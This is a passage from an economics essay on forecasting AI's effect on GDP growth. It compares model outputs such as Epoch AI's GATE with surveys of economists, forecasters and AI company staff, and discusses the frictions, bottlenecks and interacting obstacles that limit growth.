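The model's error on investment was even larger. Its planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025. The five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on all their capital projects that year, and one estimate for 2026 is $755 billion, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. Other companies also invest in AI, but far too little to close the more than 60-fold gap. The first two add-ons lower the planner's investment from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, or still about $16 trillion.

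Epoch AI warns that GATE's outputs are not Epoch's own forecasts and that the numbers are far less reliable than the general patterns. But investment drives growth in the model, so such a large gap between modeled and actual investment matters. Potlogea and Ho see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, and also suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on their profits.

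A simpler explanation is that companies build data centers only when they expect customers to pay, whereas the planner builds them because AI could do valuable work. If customers take years to reorganize, $25 trillion of data centers would stand mostly idle. Investment is rising toward GATE's figure, having roughly doubled in a year, and the mismatch doesn't establish which missing factor is responsible. Still, it suggests that the frictions Epoch AI tested are not the most important ones.

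### What economists and AI company staff expect

The Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected big advances in AI by 2030 but forecast economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2 percent.

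Respondents also considered a "rapid" scenario, in which AI in 2030 can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all factory work faster than people. Economists gave it a 14 percent chance on average. Even in that scenario, the median economist predicted growth of 3.5 percent. Economists were unsure about the longer run, but the top of their typical range for 2050 was only 7 percent.

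Forecasting Research Institute researchers also found that disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy explains more of the difference between the experts' forecasts than disagreement about how soon it will arrive. For example, an economist who expects growth of 2.3 percent without rapid AI progress and 3.5 percent with it, and who gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance, will forecast about 2.5 percent on average. Raising the chance to 50 percent lifts the forecast only to 2.9 percent. A colleague who keeps the 14 percent chance but thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 15 percent will forecast 4.1 percent.

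The survey closed before most of this year's AI advances, and economists would probably now consider rapid progress more likely. Judging by their answers, this change would barely affect their growth forecasts.

The economists' forecast of 3.5 percent growth implies a lot of friction. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth would average 3.5 percent from mid-2026 to 2030 only if the diffusion share stayed at about 10 percent, roughly where it is now. Economists who expect so little growth from such capable AI must think that firms will barely extend its use, or that physical work and other bottlenecks will hold output back much more than in the model. Some mentioned slow adoption, energy supply, trade wars and aging populations, but the survey didn't ask them to estimate the effect of each.

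In the rapid scenario, economists estimated that a government program to retrain workers would raise labor force participation by one percentage point. 72 percent of them supported the program, but they gave it a 10 percent chance of happening.

People who build AI expect much more of it than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked American adults and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions. By 2030, 39 percent of the adults and 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Among people who use AI at work, 26 percent of the adults and 59 percent of the staff said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030.

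A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), puts the number of staff at 1,334. The Korinek and Jones model gave 2030 growth of 5.4 percent with the public's median answers and 17.1 percent with the staff's. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap.

This seems to contradict the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, since here people disagree mostly about AI itself. Sacher and colleagues also found that the two groups see almost the same link between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. But the researchers used one model to convert everyone's answers into growth forecasts, so a respondent who thought licensing boards or weak demand would keep capable AI from raising GDP could not express that. The economists in the Institute's survey could, by writing down a low number.

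The staff may well be right about time savings, because they use the best models every day. But they work mainly in software and research, at a company with strong reasons to adopt its own product, so they are better guides to the gain per task than to the diffusion share in a hospital or a town hall. Discussion between technologists and economists doesn't seem to narrow their disagreement much. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes the two sides as far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because they start from different beliefs.

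### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas are economists who think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun. They nevertheless consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They accept that a textbook model can easily produce an explosion once capital replaces labor. In their view, it would take five things to happen in practice:

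1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending a large part of their income on what AI has automated.
3. Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

The second condition is the least obvious. Suppose 30 percent of spending goes to automated goods and services, and their output grows by 50 percent a year. That adds 15 percentage points to GDP growth. If these goods and services become so cheap that they make up only 5 percent of spending, the same 50 percent growth adds 2.5 points. People then spend most of their money on care, housing and other things that AI has not made as abundant, and growth in the output of those things determines how fast GDP grows.

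Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, supports Moll and Imas on the third condition. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), published by the Bennett School of Public Policy, she observes that nearly all economic studies of AI are about how much it will raise productivity, and few are about what people will want the extra output for.

Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about how high incomes will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles income in 15 years, which already sounds like a lot. Growth of 16.6 percent a year multiplies income by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30.

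Moll has bet on this view. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against them. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. The extreme scenario's growth of 15.4 percent would be almost exactly at the threshold after allowing for population growth.

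The five conditions are probably more likely to hold together than multiplying their separate chances would suggest. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17 percent. But AI good enough to automate research would also be easier for firms to adopt, and rapid growth would give investors more to invest. The more closely the conditions are correlated, the nearer the combined chance gets to 70 percent.

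Growth also probably doesn't need all five conditions. In the simplest explosive-growth model, machines that build more machines produce 30 percent growth with no new technology. The argument depends mostly on the first three conditions, and fast adoption is the one with the best evidence against it. Nolan reports that the share of American businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1 percent, though this doesn't measure how much work they do with AI.

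Neither union strength nor the concentration of AI companies appears on the list. Both mostly affect who receives the gain, so a GDP forecast can reasonably leave them out, but a wage forecast would need to include them.

### Can a modeler add frictions until growth looks normal?

Almost any model will produce the usual growth of about 2 percent a year if it includes enough frictions. Halving each of the affected task share, the diffusion share and the gain per task reduces the extreme scenario's 14.4 percent to 1.8, and a critic could give a plausible reason for each cut. Potlogea and Ho say they left their add-ons out of the default model partly because the more bottlenecks they added, the more they wondered whether they were forcing it toward a desired answer.

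Bargaining power and state capacity are also hard to express as a number. American unions are weak overall, yet the dockworkers have blocked full automation. California halted Waymo's freeway rides within days, while many state unemployment offices struggled during the pandemic. A single index of union strength or government competence would miss these differences.

Leaving a factor out of a model assigns it a value, usually zero. A model with no markup assumes that AI companies sell at cost. A model in which adoption follows a set curve whatever happens to unemployment assumes that voters and workers won't react. Nobody has measured these values, so a modeler who omits politics because it is hard to measure is still guessing, and the guess is often certainly wrong.

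Modelers already use poorly measured quantities, such as the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Under the same cost equation as before, changing this elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.9 keeps the extreme scenario's TFP gain between about 12 and 15 percent. Changing the diffusion share from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the gain from 4 to 13 percent. Over a few years, then, the diffusion share, which economists usually guess roughly, matters far more than the elasticity, which they have spent decades estimating. That would change if AI could do nearly everything.

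The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that official GDP figures can overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting huge spending on equipment, and can understate its wider effect on productivity.

The worry about forcing an answer is still justified, so each friction should explain something besides low growth. If firms are slow to reorganize, AI should do little of the work even at firms that pay for it. If regulation is the obstacle, use should stall in medicine and law while it climbs elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) similarly proposes watching whether adoption speeds up beyond technology and finance, in regulated fields such as health care. It contrasts Goldman Sachs, which expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with the OECD, which expects barely half a point and puts more weight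 on institutional obstacles.

Modelers should also include the forces that speed up AI adoption, because including only those that slow it would bias the forecast downward. High wages give firms a reason to automate, recessions can trigger bursts of automation, and AI can help firms install AI.

AI growth models can safely leave out some factors. For example, a constant markup has little effect on a GDP forecast while AI prices are falling as fast as they are now.

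### Why the effects can't simply be multiplied

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that they don't decisively rule it out. Obstacles that are each too weak to prevent explosive growth could still prevent it together. Three obstacles that each remove a third of the gain would leave about 30 percent of it if they acted independently, but obstacles usually interact.

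Suppose licensing laws keep AI out of 22 percent of the work it could affect, and cautious organizations refuse it for 30 percent. Multiplying the remaining shares (0.78 × 0.70) leaves 55 percent of the work open to AI. But that figure rises to 70 percent if the cautious organizations are the same hospitals and law firms that the licensing laws cover, and falls to 48 percent if they are entirely different organizations.

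Delays can also overlap. A hospital that needs two years for approval and two years to rebuild its records system will be ready in two years if it does both at once, and in four if it waits for approval before starting the rebuild.

One factor can also change the size or direction of another's effect. A union that raises pay gives employers more reason to automate, unless it can also block the machines. A dominant AI company that charges more slows adoption but strengthens the bargaining position of workers whose employers would otherwise threaten to replace them. *The AI Layoff Trap* finds that more competition among firms and more productive AI can make excessive automation worse. In that setting, a modeler who raised the gain per task without adjusting demand would overstate the benefit.

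Political responses may depend on the outcomes being forecast. For example, a legislature might freeze AI use in cognitive jobs once unemployment rises sharply. In the modest scenario, unemployment barely changes, so the legislature does nothing. In the extreme scenario, it might act at the start of 2029, when people use AI for about 42 percent of the affected work. The TFP gain would then stop near 10 percent instead of reaching 14 percent in 2030. Reducing both forecasts by the same factor for "political friction" would lower the modest one for no reason and wouldn't explain why the extreme one fell.

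Capturing this would require a separate equation for how the diffusion share responds to AI prices, unemployment and the law. Nobody has enough data to estimate such an equation for AI yet. A modeler can still run the same forecast under several consistent combinations of assumptions, such as cheap AI with strict licensing or expensive AI with weak unions, and see which results hold in all of them.
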